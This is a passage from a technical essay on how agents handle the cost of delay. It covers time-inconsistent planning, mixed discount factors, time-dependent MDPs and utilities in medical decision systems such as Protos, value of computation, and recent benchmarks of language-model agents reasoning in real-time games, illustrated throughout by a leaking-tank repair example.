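| 9 | 10 | 106 | day 10 |

The crew arrives on day 10, although every plan included the neighbours and would have been right if the leak had begun on the morning the plan was made. The agent's state has to include the time since the leak began or the leak's current size. Adding the time remaining would not help, because the agent already knows how many days are left before the last slot.

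People postpone things in a similar way. Akerlof (1991), in *Procrastination and Obedience*, describes how a series of small errors can add up to a large loss, and Kleinberg and Oren, in *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, work through his example of a package that he kept failing to send. Each day of delay costs 1, and sending the package costs c whatever the day, so the best plan is to send it at once. Suppose, though, that a cost due today feels b times as large as it is, with b above 1. On day t, sending the package now seems to cost bc + t, and sending it tomorrow c + t + 1. If (b − 1)c is more than 1, tomorrow looks better, and the same is true each following day until the last. With c = 10, a bias of 20% (b = 1.2) is enough to cause this delay.

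Economists call such planning time-inconsistent because the agent abandons its plan even though nothing unexpected has happened. The tank agent does so because of a faulty forecast and Akerlof because of a bias, a difference that matters when the harm grows. Consider an agent that knows the leak's true age but treats a bill due today as 5% larger than it is. On day 7, starting now seems to cost about 683 and waiting a day about 663, so it waits. On day 8 the figures are 630 and about 632, so it starts, one day late. The harm has grown enough to outweigh the bias. With a clock that keeps restarting, the agent always sees the first day of the leak, so the growing harm never prompts it to start.

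Kleinberg and Oren represent a task as a network of steps that each take some effort, and have a biased agent choose a path through it. They prove that whenever such an agent expends much more effort than necessary, the network must contain a large version of the package problem. They also show that removing options can help. Suppose a student plans to do two projects in the last week of a course, then drops out when that week comes. The student can finish if the instructor sets an earlier deadline for the first project. If the contractor's last slot were on day 7, the agent with the restarting clock would start on day 7 too, but somebody would have to know that day 7 was the right deadline.

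Agents that overweight the present sometimes begin a task and then abandon it. If the task were repairing a leaking tank, such an agent would pay for half the repair while the leak continued. *Delta Matters* (Akagi and Kurashima, 2026) finds that ordinary discounting makes these agents more likely to abandon a task, but never causes abandonment on its own.

An agent that knows its preferences will change can plan around the change. *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (2015) studies problems in which, as with the tank, the only decision is when to stop waiting. It compares three agents: a naive one that re-solves the problem at every moment, one that binds itself to its first plan, and a "sophisticated" one that looks for a plan its later selves will want to keep. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (Gan, Hennes and colleagues, 2023) treats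 these later selves as players in a game. Its agent at first prefers 110 at step 4 to 100 at step 3, because its discount factor is 0.95. One step later the factor has dropped to 0.75, and the agent prefers the 100. A plan that no later self would abandon always exists, but Gan and colleagues show that finding even its first action can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Correcting the clock is much easier than finding such a plan, which also requires the agent to know how its judgement will change. An agent whose clock restarts unnoticed doesn't know this.

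### Discounting the task quickly and the harm slowly

Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent's plans stay stable in every environment if and only if the weights it gives future events at any later time are its original weights multiplied by a single constant. This multiplication leaves the order of its options unchanged. If the weights depend only on how far away an event is, only a constant discount factor meets this condition, as the economist Robert Strotz had shown in 1955. Small departures from the condition, such as rounding errors, cause only small losses.

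A designer who takes external harm seriously may want more than one discount factor. The owner's money might be discounted by 10% per step, and the neighbours' losses by 1% or not at all. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) shows that the sum of two such objectives is not stable over time, even though each is stable alone.

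In one example, an agent can work or play at each step. Play earns 0.5, discounted by a factor of 0.5 per step, and work earns 0.3, discounted by a factor of 0.9. Playing forever is worth 1.00, working forever 3.00, and playing once before working forever 3.20. So the agent plays now and plans to work from the next step on. At the next step it faces the same choice and plays again, so it ends up playing forever, which is worth only 1.00.

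The general theorem assumes that the separate objectives and the combined one all satisfy standard axioms of rational choice and keep their plans over time. It also assumes that if every separate objective ranks two options equally, so does the combined one. It then follows from a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi that the combined value is a weighted sum, V = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂, apart from a constant that makes no difference to the choice. Each value equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes next, which we can write as Vᵢ = Rᵢ + γᵢVᵢ′. The future part of the sum is therefore

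w₁γ₁V₁′ + w₂γ₂V₂′

But if the combined objective has a discount factor γ of its own and the weights stay fixed, the future part must also equal

γ(w₁V₁′ + w₂V₂′)

The two expressions agree for all possible futures only if γ₁ = γ₂ = γ. If the discount factors differ, no Markovian reward (one that depends only on the present state and action) can combine the objectives.

In Pitis's remedy, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor after every step, so it needs to remember one extra number per objective. In the example, the weights on the second day are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working from then on is worth 2.70 and playing one more day before working is worth 2.68, so the agent works as planned.

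For the tank, suppose the agent discounts the bill by a factor of 0.9 a day and doesn't discount the neighbours' loss. On day 0, the best plan is to start on day 7. If the agent replans each morning and resets the bill's weight to 1, then on day 7 waiting another day seems to save 110 and add only 63 of harm, so it waits and eventually starts on day 9. With Pitis's correction, the bill's weight has fallen to 0.48 by day 7. Waiting then saves only about 53, which is less than the added harm, so the agent starts on day 7 as planned.

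The restarting clock is a case of the same problem. A formula that starts from 10 every morning and grows by 30% a day works like a constant harm with a "discount factor" of 1.3, added to a bill with a factor of 1. Pitis's rule would multiply the harm's weight by 1.3 each day, which restores the leak's true size.

When the task has a discount factor of 0.9 and the harm 0.99, the harm's relative weight rises by 10% per step. It is 2.6 times its original value after ten steps and 117 times after fifty. An agent that applies this rising weight prioritizes the task at first and avoiding the harm later. If the weight is fixed instead, the agent plans at every step to make the same switch later and keeps postponing it.

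This solution keeps plans stable by letting the first day's preferences govern all later ones, even if the owner learns on day 5 that the neighbours drink the water. Pitis discusses this drawback at length and proposes a compromise in which the influence of older preferences fades gradually. In one test, where the agent's preferences shift over ten steps, a slow fade gives the first planner 3.198 of a possible 3.200 and still lets the later preferences take over. The theorem also does not determine the combined discount factor. Pitis calls this a normative question and warns against accepting an answer just because it seems to work.

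### Putting the date into the state

*Exact Solutions to Time-Dependent MDPs*, by Boyan and Littman, introduces a model that avoids both discounting and the restarting clock. It extends the state from x to (x, t), where x is the situation and t is continuous time, so transitions and rewards can depend on the date. In the main example, a commuter chooses between driving and taking the train, and the value of each choice rises and falls with the timetable and the rush hour.

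Their model also lets the agent wait, which they call "dawdling", and waiting brings a reward of K(x, t) per unit of time. The best value at time t comes from choosing the moment t′ at which to act:

V(x, t) = max over t′ ≥ t of [ ∫ₜᵗ′ K(x, s) ds + A(x, t′) ]

Here A(x, t′) is the value of acting at once at time t′. Boyan and Littman use K for such things as the scientific value of keeping a telescope on a star, but it can just as well be negative, and that gives a harm rate a natural place in the model. For the tank, K is −10 × 1.3^s and A is −(1000 − 50t′). The agent should wait until the harm rate reaches the 50 a day that waiting saves, which happens at

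t′ = ln 5 / ln 1.3 ≈ 6.1

In whole days, this is day 7, as before. An agent that replans on day 3 gets the same date, because t measures the leak's age. An agent that first looks on day 8 finds that it should start immediately.

Exact solutions require K to be constant over stretches of time, which turns the leak into a series of steps, and they allow each action only a limited set of possible durations. Under these restrictions, Boyan and Littman's method solved a telescope schedule with 100 targets in about 18 seconds, against 154 for a standard model that divided the night into small intervals. *A Solution to Time-Varying Markov Decision Processes* (2016) argues that the restrictions make the framework less applicable in many realistic settings. Rachelson, Fabiani and Garcia, in *TiMDPpoly*, relax them by allowing curves instead of straight lines and steps. They found that even simple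 problems that met the original conditions needed approximation, because the value function broke into more and more pieces until the numbers became unreliable. Their algorithm merges neighbouring pieces as long as the error stays below a chosen limit. A small error of this kind is probably acceptable when the harm rate is itself only an estimate.

The horizon is harder to remove. Rachelson and colleagues observe that in practice people know how a problem changes with time only up to some date T, and their model gives everything after T a value of zero. A time-dependent agent with T set at day 10 would still buy the patch that fails on day 12. To prevent this, the designer has to charge the agent for the condition of the tank on day 10. Any charge above 526 for a patched tank makes the real repair on day 7 the better plan.

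## Writing the cost of delay as a function of time

Boyan and Littman's model has a place for the harm rate, but somebody still has to write the function that goes there. Decision analysts worked on this problem from the late 1980s, mostly with emergency medicine in mind. Their main tool is time-dependent utility, which scores an action by what it does, by the state of the world and by when it begins. Horvitz and Seiver (2013), in *Time-Critical Action*, a conference paper from 1997, write it as

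u(A, H, t)

Here A is the action, H is the hidden condition that the action should correct, such as a disease or a leak, and t is how long that condition has lasted when the action begins. Horvitz and Rutledge (2013) also count t from the onset of the patient's emergency in *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty*, a conference paper from 1991. An agent that measures t this way does not restart the clock, but it needs to know when the condition began.

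The usual alternative is to model every intermediate step. In a bleeding patient, blood volume falls, then blood pressure, then the supply of oxygen to the organs, and each step has a probability that depends on the earlier ones and on the treatment. Horvitz and Seiver skip these steps and ask an expert how good the outcome will be if treatment A begins after t minutes of condition H. They report that this made it easier to build Vista, a system that helped NASA's ground controllers respond to faults in the Space Shuttle's propulsion. But the resulting function doesn't show how the harm comes about, so if conditions change partway through, for example because somebody half-closes a valve on the second day, the expert has to supply a new curve.

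For the tank, which has one possible action and one condition, u is minus the sum of the repair bill and the neighbours' loss, so u is highest on day 7.

### Urgency, deadlines and the trouble with a flat charge

Horvitz and Seiver list a few shapes of the cost function that recur in practice. Under urgency, the loss rises with every moment of delay. With a deadline, delay causes little or no loss up to some moment and a large loss after it. With an uncertain deadline, the agent has only a probability distribution over when that moment will come.

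Engineers who build real-time computing systems use a similar function, called a time/utility function, which gives the value of completing a job at each possible moment. An ordinary deadline is a function that drops from 1 to 0 when the deadline passes. When several jobs need the same processor, the scheduler tries to order them to maximize total utility. Most time/utility functions consist of straight lines, which are easier to specify and to schedule. Their value depends on when a job ends, whereas u(A, H, t) depends on when it begins. The start and end times differ only by a constant if every repair takes equally long, but a larger leak may well take longer to repair.

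For urgency, Horvitz and Rutledge use two formulas:

linear: u(A, H, t) = u(A, H, t₀) − ct, never falling below zero

exponential: u(A, H, t) = u(A, H, t₀) × e^(−kt)

The linear form subtracts the same amount of utility, c, every second. The exponential form subtracts the same fraction of whatever utility remains, so the largest losses come first. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, call the linear case a fixed time cost and give the example of keeping a taxi waiting. They add that, strictly speaking, no such environment exists, because utility has a finite range and an agent can't keep losing c per second forever. They consider a linear charge a useful approximation when the times and costs are reasonably small.

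The linear approximation is a bad one for the tank, even over ten days. A charge of 10 a day, the leak's rate on day 0, leaves the repair on day 10, just as a forecast of a constant leak did. Raising the charge doesn't help much either. With a flat charge of c a day, the total that the agent minimises is

1000 − (50 − c)t

which is a straight line, so its lowest point lies at one end. The agent starts on day 10 for any charge below 50 and on day 0 for any charge above it. No flat charge makes it choose day 7. A designer who kept raising the charge would see no effect at all, and then the start date would jump by ten days.

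The exponential form has a similar defect. Suppose the designer values the neighbours' water at 1,000 and chooses k so that ten days of delay produce the correct total loss of 426. k is then about 0.056, which gives a loss of 54 on the first day and 33 on the last. An agent that compares whole plans starts on day 10, since waiting until then saves 500 and loses 426. An agent that looks only one day ahead starts on day 0, because the first day's loss of 54 is more than the 50 saved by waiting a day. Both dates are wrong because the formula makes the damage greatest at the beginning, when the leak actually does the most damage at the end.

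The notation of Horvitz and Rutledge lets a designer chain several formulas together, and a rough chain is good enough here. If the charge is 13 a day for the first three days, 29 a day for the next three, and 75 a day after that, the agent waits through the first two periods and starts on day 6. The true total is then about 828, less than 2 above the best possible. The designer needs a curve that steepens at about the right time, and the exact growth rate matters less.

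Russell and Subramanian consider an agent that can run three decision procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The best procedure to run depends on how delay reduces the value of an answer.

| Cost of delay | What the agent should run | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Known deadline after 6 seconds | the 5-second procedure | 0.50 |
| Fixed cost of 0.05 per second | the 7-second procedure | 0.70 − 0.35 = 0.35 |
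| Deadline equally likely at any moment in the first 10 seconds | the 2-second procedure, then the 5-second one | 0.25 on average |

In the last row, the 5-second procedure alone would do equally well on average, but the agent would have no answer if the deadline came at three seconds. In a simulated mail-sorting machine, where the next letter arrives at an unpredictable time, a well-chosen sequence of procedures beat the best single one by about 7% at the best arrival rate. The advantage grew as arrival times became more variable.

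Russell and Subramanian also separate uncertain deadlines that come with an announcement from those that don't. They call the announcement a herald, and write that an agent without one "is walking blindfolded towards the utility cliff". The tank example shows how much a herald can be worth. Suppose the leak does no harm until it reaches the neighbours' well, when it costs them 400 at once, and that a repair begun that same morning still prevents the loss. If the agent knows the leak will reach the well on day 8, it books the repair for that day and pays 600.

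Now suppose the day is equally likely to be any from 1 to 10. If the agent learns nothing in the meantime, each day it waits after the first adds 40 to the expected loss (a tenth of 400) but saves 50, so it waits until day 10. The bill is 500, the neighbours lose 360 on average, and the expected total is 860. If a sensor sounds an alarm on the morning of the day itself, and a crew can come at once, the agent waits for the alarm. The average bill is then 725 and the neighbours lose nothing. Without the sensor, no change to the charge for waiting would have done as well, because the agent would still not have known the day.

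### Asking what a minute of delay costs

For medical emergencies, Horvitz and Rutledge get the numbers for the formulas by asking a decision maker to consider a gamble. The person imagines having an acute illness that doctors will start to treat at time t, with an uncertain outcome. The alternative is a hypothetical treatment that kills immediately and painlessly with probability p, and otherwise removes the illness instantly, so that life continues as if nothing had happened. The interviewer looks for the p at which the person has no preference between the two.

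If life as it was before the illness has a utility of 1 and death has a utility of 0, the utility of treatment at time t is 1 − p. Repeating the question for a later time t′ gives a higher p because treatment has become less attractive. The difference between the two probabilities is the cost of the delay.

These differences are often small, so the unit is the micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of immediate, painless death. Suppose someone would accept up to 1,000 micromorts to avoid a one-minute delay in treatment, and up to 1,600 to avoid a two-minute delay. The second minute then adds 600 micromorts, or 10 per second. Horvitz and Rutledge call this rate the micromort flux, which is the medical version of a harm rate. A model by the decision analyst Ronald Howard converts small risks of death into money, so a designer could put the flux on the same scale as financial costs.

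The gamble puts very different losses (pain, disability, a shorter life) on one scale, and the person never has to say what ninety seconds of low oxygen is worth. But it requires people to distinguish between risks of 0.10% and 0.16%, which most of us probably can't do without a lot of help. An expert supplied the numbers for Protos, an experimental system that decides how long to compute before recommending a treatment.

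One curve per disease is still too coarse, because two patients with the same disease can deteriorate at very different speeds. Protos therefore starts from a default curve for a typical case and adjusts it if it receives the patient's vital signs. An emergency-room physician supplied functions that raise or lower the flux according to age, heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen. Horvitz and Rutledge call this "a modest initial approach" and note that determining a particular patient's utilities is itself a problem of diagnosis under uncertainty. The scheduling agent could similarly start from the growth rate of a typical leak and correct it after each pressure-gauge reading.

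The interview is harder to use for an external harm, because it works only when the person who answers would also bear the delay. The tank's owner has no stake in the neighbours' water, so the interviewer would have to question the neighbours.

### The expected cost of delayed action

An agent seldom knows the condition H for certain. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) describes a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has difficulty breathing. If she is in respiratory failure and nobody puts her on a ventilator, she risks cardiac arrest. If she isn't, ventilating her exposes her to pneumonia, and she may be hard to wean off the ventilator. Delay reduces the value of ventilating her only if she is in respiratory failure, in which case the value eventually falls to no more than that of leaving her untreated.

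We can make up utilities that fit this description:

| | Respiratory failure | No respiratory failure |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilator now | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Ventilator after a delay | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| No ventilator | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Suppose the probability of respiratory failure is 0.4. The ventilator is now worth 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.74 on average, and doing without it is worth 0.68. After the delay, the ventilator is worth only 0.62, so the best choice is to do without it.

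Horvitz and Seiver define the expected cost of delayed action as the value of the best action now minus the value of the best action later:

ECDA = max over A of Σ p(H) u(A, H, t₀) − max over A of Σ p(H) u(A, H, t)

The sums run over the possible conditions, and p(H) is the probability of each given the evidence. In the example, the cost of delay is 0.74 − 0.68 = 0.06. An agent that only compared using the ventilator now with using it later would put the cost at 0.12, because it would ignore the option of choosing a different treatment later. The better choice changes during the delay even though the evidence doesn't. The probability of failure is 0.4 throughout, but the threshold above which the ventilator is better rises from one third to one half.

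The measure is most useful when several people need help at once. Horvitz and Seiver built an experimental system to help paramedics decide whom to move first after an accident. In one of their examples, an unconscious motorcyclist most likely has a severe and permanent brain injury, for which faster transport typically makes no difference. But there is a 10% chance of bleeding inside the skull, which calls for immediate transport.

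Suppose, with invented survival figures, that the motorcyclist has a 20% chance of surviving the permanent injury whenever he arrives, and that an hour's delay lowers his chance of surviving a bleed from 80% to 30%. The delay then lowers his overall chance of survival by 0.1 × 0.5, or 5 percentage points. A second patient has a 60% chance of abdominal bleeding and otherwise has a fracture. An hour's delay lowers survival from 90% to 70% for the bleeding and from 95% to 94% for the fracture, so it lowers this patient's overall chance by 12.4 points. With one ambulance, the second patient should go first, although the motorcyclist is much closer to death. Triage also comes closer to an external harm than the rest of this work does, since moving one patient delays another. The system can weigh that delay only because the calculation includes both patients.

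Horvitz and Seiver then refine the measure to allow for an unknown onset, for what happens during the wait, and for later mistakes.

If nobody knows when the process began, the agent has to average over its possible ages. For a single action and a known condition, the cost of a further delay Δ is

Σ p(d) × [ u(A, H, d) − u(A, H, d + Δ) ]

where p(d) is the probability that the process is already d days old. For a steady harm, the age makes no difference. For a growing one, it isn't enough to plug in the average age. If the agent finds a leak that is equally likely to be new or six days old, three more days will cost the neighbours either 40 or 193, an average of 116. A leak of the average age, three days, would cost them only 88. The agent that averages correctly starts the repair three days after finding the leak, the one that uses the average age starts after four, and one that assumes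 a fresh leak starts after seven.

What happens while everyone waits also matters. Every cost of delay assumes some default state of control, such as a patient lying untreated or a tank with its pump still running. Horvitz and Seiver therefore add the default to the utility function, although they leave it out of most of their formulas for simplicity. Changing the default can be worth some delay. Paramedics can stabilise a patient at the roadside, which takes a time t(l) but has the same effect as removing a time tₑ from the course of the injury. The effective duration changes from t to

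t − tₑ + t(l)

If a crew spends ten minutes treating a patient before a half-hour journey, and the treatment undoes the equivalent of fifteen minutes of untreated injury, the patient arrives with the equivalent of 25 minutes of untreated injury, compared with 30 if the crew had left at once. If the treatment undoes only five minutes, the total is 35, and the crew should have left at once. A temporary clamp on the tank can be judged the same way.

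The formula for the cost of delay also assumes that whoever acts at time t will choose the best action. To allow for mistakes, Horvitz and Seiver replace the second maximum with an average over the actions people are likely to take, and call the result the expected cost of delay and misdiagnosis. If there is a 50% chance that the night shift will put the woman on a ventilator after the delay, her expected utility is halfway between 0.62 and 0.68, and the cost of waiting is 0.09 instead of 0.06. Horvitz and Seiver describe the simpler measure as an upper bound on the cost of delay, but by their formulas it can never exceed the measure that includes mistakes, so a designer who uses it should treat it as optimistic.

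### When further thought stops paying

Part of the delay usually comes from the agent's own deliberation. In a workshop paper from 1987, Horvitz, in *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints*, separates the value of the decision that an agent reaches from the cost of reaching it. That cost includes the time the computation takes. Two years later, Horvitz and his colleagues defined the expected value of computation, which in the simplest case is

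value of computation = expected improvement in the decision − cost of the extra delay

The agent should keep thinking while this is positive and act when it reaches zero. It needs an algorithm that has a usable answer at any moment and improves it over time.

Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, solve a simple case exactly. The quality of the answer after t seconds is 1 − e^(−kt), so it improves quickly at first and then more slowly. Delay costs c per second. The agent should stop when another second of thought improves the answer by no more than it costs, which happens at

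t* = ln(k/c) / k

With k = 0.1 and c = 0.04, the agent should think for 9.16 seconds, and the value of the answer minus the cost of delay is 0.23. Doubling c to 0.08 reduces the thinking time to 2.23 seconds and the net value to 0.02. If c is at least as large as k, the agent should act without thinking.

Horvitz and Breese note that the rate of any steadily rising cost function can take the place of c. If the cost of delay itself grows at a rate r, so that each second costs c × e^(rt), the same reasoning gives

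t* = ln(k/c) / (k + r)

With c = 0.04 and a cost of delay that grows by about 10% per second (r = 0.1), the ideal thinking time is 4.58 seconds, half of what it was. The ideal time also depends on when the process began. If it had already been running for ten seconds when the agent began to think, the cost of delay would already be about 0.109 per second, which is more than k, so the agent should act at once. Under a flat cost fixed at its value at the onset, the agent would have thought for nine seconds.

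Later work often still uses a constant penalty. In one test problem in *Learning to select computations* (2017), the agent predicts which of two outcomes is more likely. It gains 1 for a correct prediction, loses 1 for a wrong one, and loses a fixed amount, λ, for each further piece of evidence. This is sensible for comparing algorithms, but if such an agent decided how many quotes to collect for the tank, it would penalize the first day of delay as much as the tenth.

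An agent needs to know the cost of delay to decide when to stop thinking, but not to think well. Russell and Subramanian prove this for a "universal program", which runs a series of procedures, each designed for a deadline twice as late as the one before. In their simple example, a universal program on a machine four times as fast has an answer at any moment that is at least as good as that of a program designed for the actual deadline. The same program therefore works for urgency and for every kind of deadline. However, it can't in general determine when to stop unless it receives an alarm or some information about how the utility depends on time. This information can be a single number, the quality at which an answer is good enough, but someone who knows the cost of delay has to work it out.

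The value of computation is harder to apply when several options share one deadline. *Effort Allocation for Deadline-Aware Task and Motion Planning* (Sung, Shperberg and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that must catch a bus leaving in 30 minutes. The robot knows several routes to the station, but not how long each will take or how long it will need to plan the exact movements. Earlier work had treated each computation as a separate time-critical problem, but here a minute spent planning one route is no longer available for the others or for the journey. The paper proves that the problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case quickly. In its tests, though, a fast approximation did almost as well as a much slower search. A scheduling agent that compares several contractors before the last slot faces this kind of problem.

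### Protos and the length of deliberation

Protos applies these ideas to simplified medical problems. It computes the probability of a disease with a belief network, a diagram of which findings depend on which conditions. An exact calculation can take a long time, so Protos calculates an upper and a lower bound on the probability and gradually moves them closer together. Treatment is the better choice above a threshold probability, like the one third in the ventilator example. Once both bounds are on the same side of the threshold, more computing would not change the choice.

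Until then, Protos estimates after each short burst of computing whether another burst is worth the delay, assuming that every probability between the two bounds is equally likely. If another burst isn't worth it, Protos acts on the midpoint of the bounds.

Horvitz and Rutledge report two problems in detail, and for each they consider a slower and a faster loss from delay. In one, the patient may have a life-threatening lung condition that requires dangerous ventilation therapy, or a minor reaction that mostly clears up with little treatment. In the other, the patient has very low blood pressure caused by either heart failure or a loss of blood volume. The treatment for heart failure removes fluid from the body and the treatment for lost volume adds it, so a mistake could be fatal.

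| Problem | Loss from delay | Time before recommendation | Reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs | higher flux | 20 seconds | more computing not worth the delay |
| Lungs | lower flux | 40 seconds | choice certain |
| Heart | decay constant 0.001 | 115 seconds | choice certain |
| Heart, lower blood pressure | decay constant 0.008 | 30 seconds | more computing not worth the delay |

The recommendation was the same within each pair (no ventilation in the first, treatment for heart failure in the second), and only the time changed. In the heart failure case, if the decay constant applies per second, 115 seconds of delay at the slower rate reduced the value of correct treatment by about 11%. At the faster rate, the same delay would have reduced it by about 60%, and stopping after 30 seconds limited the loss to about 21%. Horvitz and Rutledge found that in many cases the system should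 act after completing a small fraction of the analysis.

A faster decay sometimes made Protos deliberate for longer. As delay reduces the value of treatment, the probability needed to justify treatment rises, as it did from one third to one half in the ventilator example. When this threshold moves at about the same pace as the bounds, it stays between them and the choice stays open. A designer therefore can't assume that a steeper harm curve will always make an agent act sooner.

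Protos also looked only one step ahead. At each step, a little more computing could appear worthwhile even though the expected outcome for the patient got worse over several steps. In other cases the value of computation fell to zero and later became positive again, so an agent that stopped at the first zero would have stopped too early. Horvitz and Rutledge therefore let the system look two or more steps ahead. *Reasoning, Metareasoning, and Mathematical Truth* (2013) applies time-dependent utility to a program that searches for proofs, and also warns that a single-step analysis can miss the value of computing for longer.

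Small changes in the curve could also change how long Protos computed, and sometimes which treatment it recommended. This sensitivity is probably the most important finding for anyone specifying a harm rate. Horvitz and Rutledge proposed developing ways to identify cases where it occurs. In those cases, an error in the expert's estimate of the flux may do more damage than an error in the diagnosis.

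These results only demonstrate how the method behaves. Protos wasn't used to treat patients, and Horvitz and Rutledge didn't compare its advice with that of doctors or of a system that ignored delay. They chose a few cases to illustrate particular effects and gave the system each decision problem already formulated. Rutledge, an emergency physician, supplied the medical expertise himself. The networks were small, with 37 and 81 nodes, and other algorithms could have fully solved them faster than Protos's method could. Horvitz and Rutledge acknowledge this and say they used the slower method because its bounds narrow gradually, which let them study the trade-off.

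In all the Protos cases, delay harms the patient the system is trying to help, so the objective already includes that harm. If a second patient were waiting for the same ventilator, the utility curve would not include the harm to that patient, and Protos would deliberate for just as long. The same formulas could include the second patient, but someone would have to add that patient's flux to the cost of each second of delay.

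## Language-model agents in a world that does not wait

Horvitz and Rutledge gave Protos a penalty for every second it spent computing. An agent built on a language model usually has no such penalty, and often no clock either. Before it acts, it writes out its reasoning in tokens (words or parts of words), and a hard problem can take thousands of tokens and several minutes. In 2025 and 2026, several groups tested how such agents cope when the world changes while they reason.

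### Why thinking looks free during training

Most training environments stand still until the agent acts, an assumption that *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* had already noted in Markov decision processes. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, write the change that follows as

next state = T(s, a)

where s is the current state, a is the action and T is the transition rule. The length of the reasoning appears nowhere in it. An agent that reasons for 100 tokens and one that reasons for 10,000 reach the same next state if they choose the same action, and they earn the same reward. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever raised the reward. If longer reasoning leads to a better action even slightly more often, training favours it, and nothing pushes the other way.

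This does no damage in coding or mathematics, where the problem stays the same while the agent reasons. A developer can also add a penalty for long reasoning, but a simple penalty is the same for each token whether the road is empty or a car is approaching.

In a real-time environment, the state changes at fixed intervals, whether or not the agent has an action ready. Long reasoning therefore affects the next state, which can affect the reward.

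### Games that keep moving

*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduced Real-Time Reasoning Gym, a set of three such games. In Freeway the player crosses lanes of traffic, in Snake it eats apples that soon disappear, and in Overcooked it makes soup with a scripted partner. The games measure time in tokens, so the results don't depend on the speed of the hardware. A game advances one step for every 32,000, 16,000, 8,000 or 4,000 tokens. On DeepSeek's own servers a token took about 0.047 seconds, so a step of 8,000 tokens would last roughly six minutes, which is very slow by human standards.

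Wen and colleagues compared three agents. The reactive agent used DeepSeek V3, which answers after little reasoning, and chose an action at every step. The planning agent used DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length, and could plan for several steps before carrying out its plan. The third agent, AgileThinker, ran both models at once. R1 planned without interruption, while V3 read the latest state and R1's unfinished reasoning towards the end of each step, then chose an action.

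Each agent played 32 games per setting, scored from 0 to 1. At 8,000 tokens a step, the reactive agent's average score fell from 0.89 on easy levels to 0.15 on hard ones, while AgileThinker's fell from 0.88 to 0.50. On medium levels, the planning agent's average fell from 0.92 at 32,000 tokens a step to 0.05 at 4,000, while AgileThinker's fell from 0.90 to 0.58.

One game of Snake shows both kinds of failure. By the third step, the reactive agent was heading for the nearest apple, which led it into a fatal trap three steps later. The planning agent had recognised the trap, but it was still reasoning about the first step, so the snake kept moving in its old direction. AgileThinker used the planner's warning in time to go for a safer apple.

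When R1 was cut off at a token limit, it scored 0.01 in a setting where the reactive agent scored 0.39, because the cut usually came before R1 had produced any action. AgileThinker kept its lead when the games ran on a real clock with one step every six minutes. It scored 0.88 to the reactive agent's 0.24 in Freeway, 0.45 to 0.37 in Snake, and 0.89 to 0.57 in Overcooked. The main experiments cover only DeepSeek's models because AgileThinker has to read the planner's reasoning, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't provide their models' reasoning.

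In all three games, delay only lowers the agent's own score. A collision in Freeway sends the player back to the start, which wastes steps, but the driver of the car loses nothing. Overcooked includes a partner, but the partner's wasted time affects the score only if it results in less soup.

### Training while the clock runs

AgileThinker adds a fast model to a slow one without training either to account for time. Schneider and colleagues instead trained a single small model, Qwen3-4B (four billion parameters), in versions of Frogger and Snake that kept moving.

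The training differed from ordinary training in three ways. The agent learned from games that kept changing while it reasoned. Each new state entered its context as soon as it occurred, even if the agent was still reasoning. The games also started slowly, at 1,600 tokens per game step, and this interval shrank by about a fifth every 40 training steps until it reached 50 tokens.

In Snake at 50 tokens a step, an agent with ordinary training earned 2% of the possible reward on its training tasks. Training in real-time games raised this to 55%, adding the mid-reasoning updates raised it to 60%, and adding the gradual speeding up raised it to 85%. On a task the agent had not trained on, the same three additions raised the reward from 1% to 52%, 57% and 60%. Most of the gain on the new task therefore came from training in real-time games.

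Schneider and colleagues also separated games lost through a wrong action from games lost because the agent was too slow to act. The table gives the results for an unfamiliar Frogger task, in which the frog has to cross the road and come back.

| Training | Tokens per step | Won | Lost by a wrong action | Lost by acting too late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World waits | 400 | 49.2% | 0% | 50.8% |
| World waits | 50 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
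| Reasoning cut off at each step | 400 | 97.2% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Reasoning cut off at each step | 50 | 24.2% | 75.8% | 0% |
| All three changes | 400 | 94.6% | 2.0% | 3.4% |
| All three changes | 50 | 69.3% | 11.7% | 19.0% |

At the fastest speed, the agent from the waiting world lost every game while still thinking. It never lost through a wrong move. A strict cut-off only replaced late actions with bad ones. The agent with all three changes learned to vary how long it reasoned.

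In this comparison, AgileThinker earned 18% of the reward on unfamiliar tasks, against 83% for the new training method. That doesn't contradict the earlier result, because here AgileThinker ran on the four-billion-parameter model and had 50 to 400 tokens a step instead of thousands. The new method only works in an environment whose speed the developer can control, which rules out training in the physical world.

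The reward in the basic Frogger task is 1 for reaching the far side and 0 for being hit. It includes no penalty for time, so the agent learned to hurry only because a car could end its game. If a developer trained the scheduling agent this way on the repair bill alone, it would learn to reason slowly, because each day of reasoning would bring a cheaper slot while the leak grew. Training in real time teaches an agent how delay affects its own objective, so it can help protect the neighbours only if that objective includes their loss. Neither group tested an agent whose delay harms somebody else.

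### Readings that go out of date

Time also passes between messages. Someone may ask an agent about a leak and send another question three days later, but the two messages look adjacent to the agent. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar et al., 2025) tested whether agents look something up again when they should.

Cheng and colleagues wrote 76 scenarios, from archives that hardly change to stock prices that change by the second, and built 1,864 conversations from them. Each conversation ends with a question that the agent can answer from an earlier look-up or by calling a tool for fresh data. Each conversation has three versions, with a short, medium or long gap before the last question. At least five people judged each version, and the researchers kept the 3,016 versions on which the judges clearly agreed.

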